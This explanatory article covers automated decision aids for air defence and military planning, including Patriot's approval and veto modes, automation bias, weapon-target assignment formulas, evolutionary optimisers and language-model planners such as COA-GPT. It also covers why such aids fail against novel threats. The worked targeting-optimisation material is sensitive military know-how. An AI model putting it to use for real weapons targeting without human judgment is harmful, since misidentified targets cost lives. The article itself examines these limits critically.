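# Automated decision aids for attacks and emergencies, and the loss of human interpretation when a threat is new

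## What is an automated decision aid for attacks and emergencies?

An automated decision aid, also called a decision support system, is software that assesses a situation or recommends a response, and leaves the decision to a person. Air defence crews use such software to rank approaching aircraft by the danger they pose, and ambulance services use it to work out which vehicle to send to each call. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that armed forces relied on such tools for decades before the current wave of artificial intelligence. They also caution that words like "aid" and "support" imply that the software helps the person using it, when it sometimes hinders them.

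The main appeal of these aids is speed. A radar can track more objects than a crew can think about, and an attack may leave the crew only a minute or two. Much of what outsiders know about how these aids work in practice comes from Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984 and still uses.

### One aircraft, from radar to missile

Suppose that an unknown aircraft is flying towards an airfield, and that a Patriot battery defends the airfield.

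The radar detects the aircraft. Software joins the successive echoes into a track, which is a running estimate of where the object is and how it is moving, and classifies it as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew adds information that the radar cannot pick up. They might know, for instance, that friendly jets are due back from a raid. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes this role in *Patriot Wars* as applying outside information and context.

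The next step is to identify whose aircraft it is. The system sends out a coded radio challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. If no answer comes, the aircraft may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The console shows friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. If the identity is unclear, the crew can call up the track's flight history or ask other sources, such as a radar plane. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a tactical control officer identifies the aircraft and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile.

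Once an aircraft is known not to be friendly, the next step is to evaluate how dangerous it is. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, base this evaluation on capability and intent. Capability is easier to assess because it depends on things like the size of the formation, its weapons and its distance from the airfield. Software has to infer intent from outward signs such as speed, heading, altitude, whether the aircraft has switched on the radar that guides its weapons, and whether it seems to be dodging detection. A lost airliner descending towards the runway may share several of these signs with a bomber. Roux and van Vuuren add that the decisive evidence may be scattered across space and time and may be relevant in ways that nobody expected, which makes it hard to write down a method in advance. Software can still estimate the danger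 numerically. The program in Roux and van Vuuren (2008), *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, gives every aircraft a threat value with respect to the assets on the ground and uses those values to propose engagements to the operators, who have to judge whether the ranking makes sense.

The aid then chooses a response by matching weapons to threats. A simple program takes the threats one at a time, worst first, and gives each the best weapon still available. This can leave a threat uncovered even when the weapons could cover them all. Suppose battery A can reach both of two approaching aircraft, while battery B can reach only the more dangerous one. If the program assigns A to the dangerous aircraft, no weapon is left that can reach the other. A program that considers both aircraft together will assign B to the dangerous one and A to the other. It searches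 for the allotment of weapons that scores best on an objective function, a formula that scores each complete allotment. The operator reviews the proposal and accepts, changes or rejects it.

Finally the system loads target data into a missile and launches it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Bertuccelli roughly estimated that, in this sequence, detection takes about 20 seconds, checking and identifying the target takes 10 to 60, and selecting a launcher and loading the data takes 20. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, and nearly all of the variation is in the step where people check the target. These are a student's estimates, but they are similar to what one crew expected in combat. When Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, the Patriot crew there expected to have about two minutes to succeed or fail, according to the briefing quoted in TWZ's *Largest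 Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the officer solely responsible for defending the base as a lieutenant of 25 or 26.

### Approval mode and veto mode

Designers have to decide which steps in this sequence to automate, and how far. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for that decision, including a scale of ten levels that Cummings (2014) reproduces in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 the computer acts on its own, and the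 levels differ in how much the person is told afterwards. At level 10 the person has no part at all.

Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the scale, but they differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. At Level 5, approval mode, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person consents, so nothing happens while the operator is confused, distracted or still thinking. At Level 6, veto mode, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time, so the same confusion results in a launch. Patriot has both modes. In semi-automatic mode, as Hawley explains, the system will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it will fire unless an operator halts it.

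Parasuraman and colleagues applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so one system can rank high on the scale for analysis and lower for the decision. Patriot in semi-automatic mode is an example. According to the US Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the software works out which tracks are hostile and in what order to engage them, and presents the result to the operators. The mode affects only the next step, in which the system either executes the engagements or waits for a command. A crew in approval mode therefore still decides whether to fire, but unless it also does the identification by hand, it has little part in the classification on which that decision rests.

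The main reason to choose veto mode is the threat of ballistic missiles. Hawley, who is wary of automatic fire, accepts that the details of engaging one are too complex and too fast for a person to handle directly. To a crew under attack, failing to launch also looks much worse than shooting down a friendly aircraft. Bertuccelli estimates that the first error could mean thousands of deaths and the second fewer than ten. This is a decent argument when the target really is a missile, but a much weaker one when it might be a friendly jet. The Army's original guidance was to keep Patriot out of automatic mode. Crews began to use that mode in combat against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and in 2003 Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft.

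Hawley criticizes the automatic setting as nearly all-or-nothing. Once the crew has switched it on, an operator has few opportunities to influence how the software conducts an engagement, short of stopping it.

### Where a decision aid becomes an autonomous weapon

A decision aid describes a situation, predicts how it will develop or recommends what to do, and a person makes the particular decision to attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Such a weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. A weapon with an override button is still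 autonomous, because it can work without anyone pressing the button.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision aid causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Their safeguards therefore differ. For the weapon, they are mostly limits that people set beforehand on the types of target, the area and the duration, along with some means of stopping it. With a decision aid, safety depends on whether the user can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

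Blanchard and Bruun use Patriot to show that the division between decision aids and autonomous weapons is not always clear. The same radar, software and missiles make up a decision aid in one setting and an autonomous weapon in the other. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend on its configuration, rules of engagement and chain of command, and not only on its engineering.

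The line between a decision aid and an autonomous weapon can also blur without anyone switching modes. Suppose an operator in approval mode has ten seconds for each recommendation. That is long enough to see a red symbol and press a button, but not to look up the flight history, call the radar plane and wonder why an attacker would approach so slowly. The operator still formally consents, but that consent adds almost no information to what the software has already produced. Blanchard and Bruun call a decision aid in this condition a de facto autonomous weapon, and attribute the problem to speed combined with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. Hawley reached much the same view from experience. He argues that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. American air defence has long required "positive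 human control", but nobody ever defined the phrase clearly, and Hawley found that officials would consider the requirement met by little more than a person's presence at the console. The current demand for meaningful human control is an attempt to require more, namely that people have enough information, time and authority to direct a use of force and answer for it.

Approval mode still has value because an operator who hesitates prevents a launch, whereas in veto mode the launch would go ahead. How much protection this gives depends on whether the operator has the time and knowledge to hesitate in the right cases.

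### Interpretation, the design envelope and brittleness

Interpretation means deciding what kind of situation one is in before choosing how to respond. Cummings gives an example from the cockpit. When a warning goes off, pilots find the right procedure in a manual and follow it. Following the procedure is easier than finding it, because the same alarm sound can indicate several different failures, and the pilots must work out which one has occurred before they know which procedure to use.

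Military writers often call this "orienting", a term from the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd, who divided decisions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd thought most of the mental effort went into orienting. Roux and van Vuuren describe a decision-maker breaking a problem down until the pieces resemble situations for which a plan already exists. This works well when the resemblance is genuine, but the decision-maker will reach for a plan just as readily when it is superficial.

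A system's design envelope is the range of situations that engineers built and tested it for. Patriot's automatic mode, for example, uses logic outside the envelope it was designed for. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Letting the computer run the battle was reasonable for Safeguard, which had only one job, in a war in which people would tolerate enormous risks. Patriot works lower down, where the air is far more cluttered and mistaken identity is much more likely.

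A brittle system works well under the conditions it was designed for but fails abruptly, and often without warning, outside them. For example, an ambulance route planner can find the quickest way across a city every time until a flood destroys a bridge that is still on its map. It then sends the ambulance to the missing bridge, and the route on the screen looks the same as all the good ones. Hawley attributes Patriot's brittleness to algorithms that operate in black and white, which leaves the grey cases to the operators, if they have the time and expertise to deal with them.

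### Rules, optimisers and systems trained on data

Decision aids choose in different ways, and each way puts the edge of the envelope in a different place.

Programs with fixed rules follow instructions written in advance and give the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues mention a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A rule in air defence might mark as hostile any fast aircraft that heads for the airfield and does not answer the radio challenge. Anyone can read and dispute such a rule. However, it applies whenever its conditions are met, so it can mark a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder and a damaged engine as hostile.

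Optimisers generate many candidate responses to a situation instead of looking up a stored one, score them with an objective function and keep the best, so they can produce a plan that no engineer thought of. But they cannot account for anything left out of the model. Cummings calls optimisation algorithms "notoriously brittle" because they use only the measurable variables that designers judged important, and no designer can list everything that might matter when weather or an enemy's movements are involved. She also doubts that "optimal" has a stable meaning when circumstances keep changing, and suggests that under time pressure a robust plan that is good enough is often preferable to the best one.

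Systems trained on data learn from examples, through a procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. Software learns to pick out vehicles in drone footage this way, as in the American military's Project Maven. Language models are also trained systems, which learn from huge quantities of text. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American company that advertised a chatbot to help choose a munition for a given target. Cummings's low opinion of learning software is dated, because she wrote in 2014, when such software was crude. Her point about optimisers has held up better, since it concerns what designers leave out rather than how fast computers are. Trained systems have a related weakness, which is that they are prone to fail in settings unlike those they were designed for. Blanchard and Bruun warn that users may find these failures unpredictable or barely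 perceptible. A rulebook's limits are at least visible, whereas a language model will produce a fluent reply to almost any description of a battle, including one unlike anything in its training.

A single system may combine all of these. For example, a trained classifier labels a track, a rule uses the label to mark the track as hostile, and an optimiser picks the launcher. If the label is wrong, the system can attack the wrong aircraft even when the later steps work correctly.

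Someone therefore has to notice when the situation is outside what the system was designed for, and designers have tended to assign this task to the operator without much thought. In an earlier report for the Army, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) found that operators had to take care of whatever the system could not handle. But Patriot's designers and testers had paid little attention to what these leftover tasks were, whether people could perform them, or how to train anyone for them. Meanwhile, the crew's work had gradually shifted from operating the system to supervising it. In 2004, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended that crews train on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises".

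That advice is sensible, but it assumes that the crew can notice when something is unexpected. The software sorts tracks into categories, and may put an object that fits none of them in the nearest category. The lieutenant at the console sees only the sorted tracks and has perhaps a minute to question them. The engineers who chose the categories may understand their limits far better, but they made those choices years earlier and are not in the vehicle. It is therefore unclear who would recognise a situation the system was not built for.

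## How does an evolutionary optimiser choose a response?

Once threat evaluation has given each threat a value, an optimiser has to divide the available weapons among the threats. Researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. According to *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence* (Lötter and van Vuuren, 2016), Merrill Flood introduced the problem in 1957 and Alan Manne turned it into a mathematical model later that year.

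An evolutionary algorithm is one way to choose a response. It keeps a population of candidate plans, retains the better ones, and recombines and alters them over many rounds.

### The weapon-target assignment problem

Each threat $j$ has a value $V_j$, which is what the defenders stand to lose if it gets through. One shot from a weapon of type $i$ has a probability $p_{ij}$ of destroying threat $j$, so the threat survives the shot with probability $1 - p_{ij}$. If the shots are independent of each other, the chance of surviving several is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Writing $x_{ij}$ for the number of weapons of type $i$ fired at threat $j$, the task is to choose the $x_{ij}$ that give

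$$\min \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

The product is the probability that threat $j$ survives everything fired at it. Multiplying it by $V_j$ gives the expected loss from that threat, and the sum gives the total expected loss from all threats. The plan can use only whole weapons, and no more than the defenders have. *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) states the problem this way, and *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) still starts from essentially the same formula.

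Suppose three identical interceptors face two missiles. Missile A threatens something worth 10, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of hitting it. Missile B threatens something worth 6, and each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of hitting it. If two interceptors go to A and one to B, A survives with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for an expected loss of 0.9. B survives with probability 0.2, for an expected loss of 1.2. The total expected loss is 2.1, the lowest for any of the four ways to divide all three interceptors between the missiles.

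| Plan | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on A, one on B | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| One on A, two on B | 3.0 | 0.24 | 3.24 |
| All three on A | 0.27 | 6.0 | 6.27 |
| All three on B | 10.0 | 0.05 | 10.05 |

This example is small enough to solve without an elaborate search, by placing the interceptors one at a time, each where it removes the most expected loss. The first goes to A and saves 7, the second to B and saves 4.8, and the third to A and saves 2.1. This method always finds the best plan when all the weapons are identical, but it can fail when they differ, as it did for the two batteries in the previous section.

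With different weapons, the number of possible plans also grows quickly. If each of 20 weapons can go to any of 10 threats, there are $10^{20}$ plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all, and with one more weapon it would take ten times as long.

Ahuja and colleagues credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving, in 1986, that the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that the expected loss of a given plan is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find the best plan for every possible set of weapons and threats in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a method would also solve a huge family of other hard problems, and whether one exists is an open question. But NP-completeness only describes the worst cases. It doesn't show that any particular battle is hard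 to solve, and many large ones have turned out not to be.

### Crossing, selecting and mutating plans

The best-known evolutionary algorithms are genetic algorithms, which treat a plan as a string that can be cut and rejoined. In the three-interceptor example, a plan can be a string of three letters, each giving one interceptor's target. AAA means all three target missile A, and BBB means all three target B. A real program would start with a hundred or more random strings, but these two are enough to show how it works.

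The first operation is crossover. The program cuts both strings after the second letter and swaps the ends, which produces AAB and BBA. The parents had expected losses of 6.27 and 10.05. The children have expected losses of 2.1 and 3.24, and AAB is the best possible plan. Crossover worked here because it combined AAA's good coverage of the more valuable target with BBB's coverage of the target that AAA left uncovered.

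The next step is selection, in which the program scores all four strings with the objective function and keeps the best two, AAB and BBA. Most programs also give weaker plans some chance to breed, because otherwise copies of one early success soon fill the population. Lötter and van Vuuren's program, for instance, picks one parent for its quality and the other for being unlike the rest of the population.

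Mutation is a small random change to a string. If every string in the population were AAA, crossing them would only produce more AAA, and missile B would always get through. A mutation that changes the last letter gives AAB. Mutations are often harmful (the reverse change, from AAB to AAA, triples the expected loss), so designers keep them rare and rely on selection to remove the bad ones.

The program then repeats these steps until it reaches a set number of rounds or the scores stop improving. Stopping there doesn't prove that the best plan it has found is the best possible. With three interceptors, a person can check all eight strings by hand, but with $10^{20}$ plans the operator has to accept a good plan without that proof.

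Crossover and mutation are blind. They produce good and bad plans alike, and all the direction in the search comes from the scores.

### Several objectives at once

The formula above ignores the cost of interceptors, which air defence officers take into account. Lötter, Nieuwoudt and van Vuuren (2013), in *A multiobjective approach towards weapon assignment in a ground-based air defence environment*, used a questionnaire to ask South African military experts which weapon they would want the software to propose in various situations, and why. They extracted fourteen factors from the answers, such as the weather, terrain and available ammunition, and condensed most of them into four objectives: let as few threats as possible survive, spend as little as possible, keep the longest engagement short, and preserve the ability to fire again. Their first program used only the first two of these.

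These two objectives conflict, because firing more weapons lowers the risk but costs more. Lötter and colleagues used an algorithm called NSGA-II, the second version of the Nondominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, which lets the operator decide how much money a given reduction in risk is worth, rather than fixing that amount in advance.

NSGA-II relies on the idea of domination. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In the three-interceptor example, suppose that the defenders also want to save interceptors. Firing all three at A gives an expected loss of 6.27. Firing one at each missile gives 4.2 and uses one interceptor fewer, so it dominates. After the program has thrown out every dominated plan, four remain:

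- fire nothing and expect to lose 16;
- fire one interceptor, at A, and expect to lose 9;
- fire one at each missile and expect to lose 4.2;
- fire two at A and one at B and expect to lose 2.1.

Nobody can say which of these is best without saying what an interceptor is worth. Such a set is called a Pareto front.

In each round, NSGA-II puts the plans that no other plan dominates in the first rank. It sets those aside, puts the plans that no remaining plan dominates in the second rank, and so on. Within a rank, it favours plans that differ from their neighbours in cost and risk, so that the operator gets a varied set of choices. It then breeds as many children as there are parents, ranks both generations together and keeps the better half. Lötter and colleagues used a population of 200 plans and 350 rounds.

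The researchers tested the program on a simulated attack in which twelve weapon systems, eight with short-range missiles and four with guns, defended two sites against five aircraft. Three were attackers and two were decoys that flew over without attacking. The simulation ran in four-second steps, matching the radar's assumed refresh interval. They solved the problem at three of these steps, and the program found 5, 15 and 10 trade-off plans respectively.

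The results at the last of the three steps show why a set of trade-offs is useful. The cheapest plan cost 34,000 rand and had a risk score of 3.09 (the sum of each threat's value times its chance of surviving). Spending about a million rand more lowered the score to 2.40, but another four million lowered it only to 1.96. An officer who expects a second wave might reasonably stop after the first million, an option that a program minimising risk alone would not have shown.

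At the first step, the decoys had threat values of 0.91 and 0.92, while the real attackers had values between 0.04 and 0.06. The researchers supplied these values as if they came from an earlier threat evaluation. The most expensive plan spent about two million rand shooting at decoys. The optimiser was working correctly, because no weapon could hit the attackers at that moment and firing at the decoys was the only way to reduce the score. The set of plans also included not firing, but an officer who trusted these threat values would have had no reason to choose it except to save money.

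### Planning over time

That program treats each four-second step as if firing now had no effect on what is available later, which Lötter and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The program is an example of static assignment, in which all the weapons and threats are known and the weapons are assigned once. Dynamic assignment also decides when to fire. A simple version is to fire, see what survived, and fire again.

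Lötter and van Vuuren's later program plans the whole engagement at once. They noticed that the problem resembles a delivery problem in which a fleet of vans has to visit customers who are at home only at certain hours. The weapons are the vans, the threats are the customers, and the ammunition is the goods. A weapon can engage a given threat only during certain "fire windows", which depend on the weapon's range and the threat's expected position. In crossover, each weapon in the child plan inherits its entire schedule from one parent. In mutation, a randomly chosen weapon loses its targets and gets a new one. The program has three objectives: low threat survival, low cost, and as much ammunition as possible left in whichever weapon has the least.

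The test again involved twelve weapon systems and five aircraft, two of them decoys, but over 120 steps of four seconds. With 100 rounds, a population of 100 and 20 separate starts, the program produced twelve trade-off plans. One cost 5.17 million rand and had a risk score of 0.0378. Another cost two million rand less and left the same minimum ammunition, and its risk score was only slightly higher, at 0.0399.

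The search took 139 seconds on a desktop computer. Radars refresh every two to four seconds, so the radar picture would have been replaced dozens of times before the plans appeared. Lötter and van Vuuren thought that a more efficient programming language might make the program up to 100 times faster, cutting the search to a second or two. They also expected even a hurried version to do far better than an experienced officer with a few seconds to think, which is plausible, though they did not test it.

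Lötter and van Vuuren also worried that an officer would struggle to compare twelve schedules, each with up to ten pairings of weapon and threat, during an air raid. They suggested hiding plans that differ only slightly from another plan on every objective, with the officer setting in advance how small a difference is too small to matter. This shortens the list, but it also means deciding before the battle which differences the officer will not see.

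Faster hardware has since made computing time less of a problem. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) presents an evolutionary algorithm that runs on graphics processors, which can score many plans in parallel. The paper applies the algorithm to weapon assignment, with survival and weapon use as the objectives. On one standard mathematical test problem, the algorithm took about 10 seconds, while a version of NSGA-II on the same kind of hardware took 238 seconds.

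### Evolving a plan of attack

Genetic algorithms can also search for a course of action, a plan for which forces do what, where and when. No formula gives the value of such a plan, so the program has to estimate it by simulating the battle. Hayes and Schlabach (1998) describe the classic example, FOX-GA, a program for US Army planning staffs.

FOX-GA plans a brigade's attack on an enemy battalion. It reduces the map to a few routes of advance and a few easily defended lines, and a plan to 36 binary digits. The digits encode things like which units take which route, which of them has priority, and what would cause the commander to send in the reserve. About 45 billion combinations are valid plans, but a human staff has time to explore only a few major options.

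To score a plan, the program simulates it against six enemy plans and averages the results, which are based on each side's losses and the ground gained or lost. Training simulations could take hours for each battle, so Hayes and Schlabach built a much cruder one that let the program assess thousands of plans in a few seconds to a few minutes. About 95 per cent of the programming effort went into this simulator, and the genetic algorithm was easy by comparison.

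They also had to change how the program selects plans, because ordinary genetic algorithms tend to converge on many versions of one good plan and officers wanted real alternatives. After two parent plans produce two children, FOX-GA keeps the best of the four, along with the best of the other three that arranges its units differently on the ground from the first. At the end it shows the staff 10 to 20 plans. The officers judge these themselves and pick three to five to develop further.

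Averaging over six enemy plans favours plans that hold up in varied conditions, but it can hide a disastrous result against one of them. Suppose one plan scores 90 against five of the enemy plans and 10 against the sixth, while another scores 75 against all six. The first has the higher average, about 77, but many commanders would prefer the second. An enemy plan that is not among the six has no effect on the score. When Hayes and Schlabach wrote, they had shown the program to military users, who responded well, but had not yet measured whether it improved planning.

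### Coevolution

FOX-GA's six enemy plans never change, but a real enemy adapts. Coevolution is meant to capture this by evolving the attack and the defence against each other. McDonald and Upton (2005) explain in *Investigating the Dynamics of Competition* that each candidate is both a learner and part of the environment in which the others learn. In *A coevolutionary approach to course of action generation and visualization*, Schlabach, Hillis and colleagues (2004) applied the idea to conflicts with more than two sides, in a simulation that included terrorists and news media.

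Raj, McKendrick and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Balanced Wargames*, describe a recent evolutionary optimiser in detail. They use it to design fair wargames, not to run real defences. Their program keeps one population of attacks and another of defences. An attack consists of seven numbers, which set how many targets of each of six types to send and how fast they move. A defence consists of fifteen numbers, including how many launchers of each kind to use, where to place them and how sparingly they fire. In every round, each attack meets each defence in a simulation, so 50 attacks and 50 defences would require 2,500 battles. A plan's score combines its results against all its opponents, which discourages plans that beat only one of them. The two populations take turns to adapt.

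Coevolution removes some of the designers' assumptions about what the enemy will do, because the enemy plans are no longer fixed, but their assumptions about what the enemy can do remain. If an attack is defined by a speed and a mixture of six types of target, coevolution can find a mixture that is hard to defend against, but it can't add a seventh type.

It can also produce odd behaviour. Johnson, Melich and colleagues coevolved rules for TEMPO, a military planning game that instructors have used to teach more than 20,000 students how to allocate resources. The rules usually won their first few games against people, yet they gave little weight to information about the opponent's actions, and the researchers did not know why. Perhaps such information is less useful in TEMPO than people assume. Or perhaps the rules had evolved among opponents so similar to themselves that this information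 added little, which would be a worse sign for a defence that must handle unfamiliar attackers.

### Exact solvers

Evolutionary algorithms are no longer the obvious choice for the basic static problem, because exact solvers have improved greatly. These solvers find a plan and prove that no better one exists.

Many of them use branch and bound. The solver splits the possible plans into groups, for instance by whether weapon 1 goes to threat A. For each group it calculates an optimistic bound, a loss that no plan in the group can beat. One way to do this is to assume that every weapon is as good as the best one against each threat, which makes the problem easy to solve. If a group's bound is worse than the loss from a plan already found, the solver can discard the whole group without checking the plans in it, of which there are perhaps billions.

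In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could solve a problem with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their methods solved problems with 80 of each, and found nearly optimal plans for 200 of each within a few seconds. Andersen, Pavlikov and Toffolo (2022) came within 2 per cent of the optimum for 1,500 weapons and 1,000 targets in two hours. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) describes an exact method that solved in seconds problems that had previously taken hours. On a laptop, the method scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets, far more than any air defence crew is likely to face at once.

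So a problem's size is no longer a reason to use an evolutionary optimiser. It is still useful when the problem does not fit the formula or when the operator wants a whole set of trade-offs. FOX-GA's problem does not fit because its score comes from a simulation, which leaves a solver with no equation from which to calculate a bound.

### Reinforcement learning and language models

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, usually over many simulated battles. The training is slow, but the trained program can then respond almost at once. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) reports a model that outperforms selected exact and heuristic algorithms. An exact algorithm that finishes finds the best possible plan, so the model's advantage over the exact algorithms must be in speed or in the quality of the plan when time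 runs out. As with other trained systems, the model's performance depends on the examples it learned from.

Language models need no such training for a particular battle, since a user can describe the situation in words. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built COA-GPT at the US Army Research Laboratory. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine, the mission, the terrain and a list of the units on both sides. Within seconds it returns a plan with an order for every friendly unit, and the commander can ask for changes in plain English.

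Goecks and Waytowich tested it in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units. They generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier reinforcement-learning programs, the best of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. With feedback, the best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score.

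This is less impressive than it sounds. The enemy followed a script, defending fixed positions and flying a fixed patrol. The feedback was the same two prepared instructions every time, and these contained much of the tactical thinking, such as splitting the force to attack the enemy's artillery. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. The score added ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted ten for each friendly unit lost, so an even exchange left it unchanged. However, COA-GPT was at a disadvantage because it issued orders only once, at the start, while the human expert could control the units throughout. GPT-4 Turbo is also very weak by 2026 standards, so the experiment is little evidence of how well a current model would plan. The US Air Force has since tested newer planning software with its own personnel in its DASH trials.

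Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, used a language model for weapon assignment itself. In their simulation, a small OpenAI model assigned ten interceptors to ten targets that flew straight towards three defended sites. It answered in one or two seconds, and the interceptors stopped every target. Conventional solvers did about equally well. Autenrieb and Ostermann argue that the advantage of the language model is that nobody has to set numerical weights for distance, speed and priority.

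The advantage is smaller than it looks, because people still chose the preferences and only wrote them in English. They instructed the model to prefer short distances and high closing speeds and to put high-priority sites first. The prompt also supplied the threat levels and priorities as numbers, along with the previous assignment and an instruction to keep it unless a change was clearly better. A conventional solver could provide the first assignment, and the system went back to one if the model repeatedly gave unusable answers. In a problem this small, a conventional solver would have found the optimum of its own formula almost instantly.

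Autenrieb and Ostermann also say that the model's decisions are easier to interpret because it can explain them. This claim calls for caution, because their sample reply describes interceptors 4 and 8 as reassigned but gives an assignment identical to the previous one in the sample prompt. The sample may be meant only to show the format, but an operator with only a few seconds would probably read the explanation without comparing the two rows of numbers.

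As of late 2026, exact solvers are the strongest choice for a static problem with known numbers. Evolutionary algorithms remain useful for trade-offs and simulated battles, and reinforcement learning remains useful for quick answers to problems like those it was trained on. Language models accept the widest range of inputs, but published tests of them on these tasks are small and simple.

### What people fix beforehand

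All of these methods start from decisions that people have made, either directly or by writing the software that makes them. An assignment program, for example, needs a list of threats, a value for each threat, the chance that each weapon will hit it, and an objective.

The list comes from track classification and the values from threat evaluation. Roux and van Vuuren limited their threat-evaluation program to fixed-wing aircraft to keep the problem manageable. They also warn that the accuracy of the values usually depends heavily on data about how an enemy manoeuvres and fights, which are nearly impossible to obtain.

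The values assigned to the sites can determine the plan. In the three-interceptor example, the best plan sends two interceptors to A and one to B. If someone valued the site under missile B at 14 instead of 6, the best plan would send one to A and two to B, even though the missiles were the same. How much a power station is worth compared with a barracks is a political and moral question, and someone has to answer it with a number before the optimiser can run.

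The hit chances depend on assumptions too, although they look more like facts. Lötter and colleagues say that manufacturers normally supply them and that a full system would then adjust them for weather and terrain, but their own simulation made neither adjustment. The later program also assumed that each aircraft would keep flying in a straight line at the same speed and height, although the attackers in the scenario were going to turn, climb or dive. The formula assumes that shots succeed or fail independently, so that a second interceptor is as likely to hit as the first. But if the first missed because the target was jamming its radar, the second will probably miss too. The optimiser uses the hit chances it is given in the same way whether or not they are accurate.

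Finally, people choose the objective and the set of permitted actions. The South African experts were asked which weapon the software should propose, and they could also answer that it should wait, so the resulting programs choose among weapons and firing times. In the test of the later program, all twelve plans fired at both decoys. The program had no option to investigate them first. An officer could not have known that they were decoys either, but could have tried to find out by calling another radar station or sending a fighter to look.

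## Why do these systems fail when the threat is new?

A decision aid fails against a new threat only if the threat breaks an assumption built into the software, and many new threats don't. A ballistic missile of an unknown type still falls under gravity, so a program that calculates its impact point from its path will probably be right. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, asking for extra scrutiny of military predictions unless they rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data.

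The assumptions that fail are more often about what an object is or what an enemy will do. One wrong assumption can ruin a plan even if the arithmetic is correct.

### The three interceptors with false inputs

In the earlier example, three interceptors faced two missiles. Missile A threatened something worth 10, and missile B something worth 6. The best plan was to send two interceptors to A and one to B, for an expected loss of 2.1.

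Suppose A is really a decoy with no warhead. The defenders lose nothing if it gets through, so the only danger is B, which has a 0.2 chance of surviving its one interceptor. The true expected loss is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. Firing all three interceptors at B would have reduced it to 6 × 0.2³ = 0.048, which is 25 times smaller.

The plan would also look good to anyone who later compared results with forecasts, because the program forecast a loss of 2.1 and the average loss is 1.2.

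Now suppose that A is a friendly aircraft. The two interceptors destroy it with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The objective function counts only the damage done by threats that survive, so it treats the shootdown as a success and reduces the expected loss from A from 10 to 0.9. If the defenders value the aircraft and its crew at 10, the true expected loss is 9.1 + 1.2 = 10.3, but the program still calculates 2.1.

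In both cases the mistake was in the label on A.

### Closed lists

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that traditional classification methods must put every object into one of the classes they were trained on, even if it belongs to none of them.

A typical neural network does this in two steps. It first computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

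$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so if the list contains only "aircraft" and "missile", the system divides all of the probability between those two, even when the object is a weather balloon.

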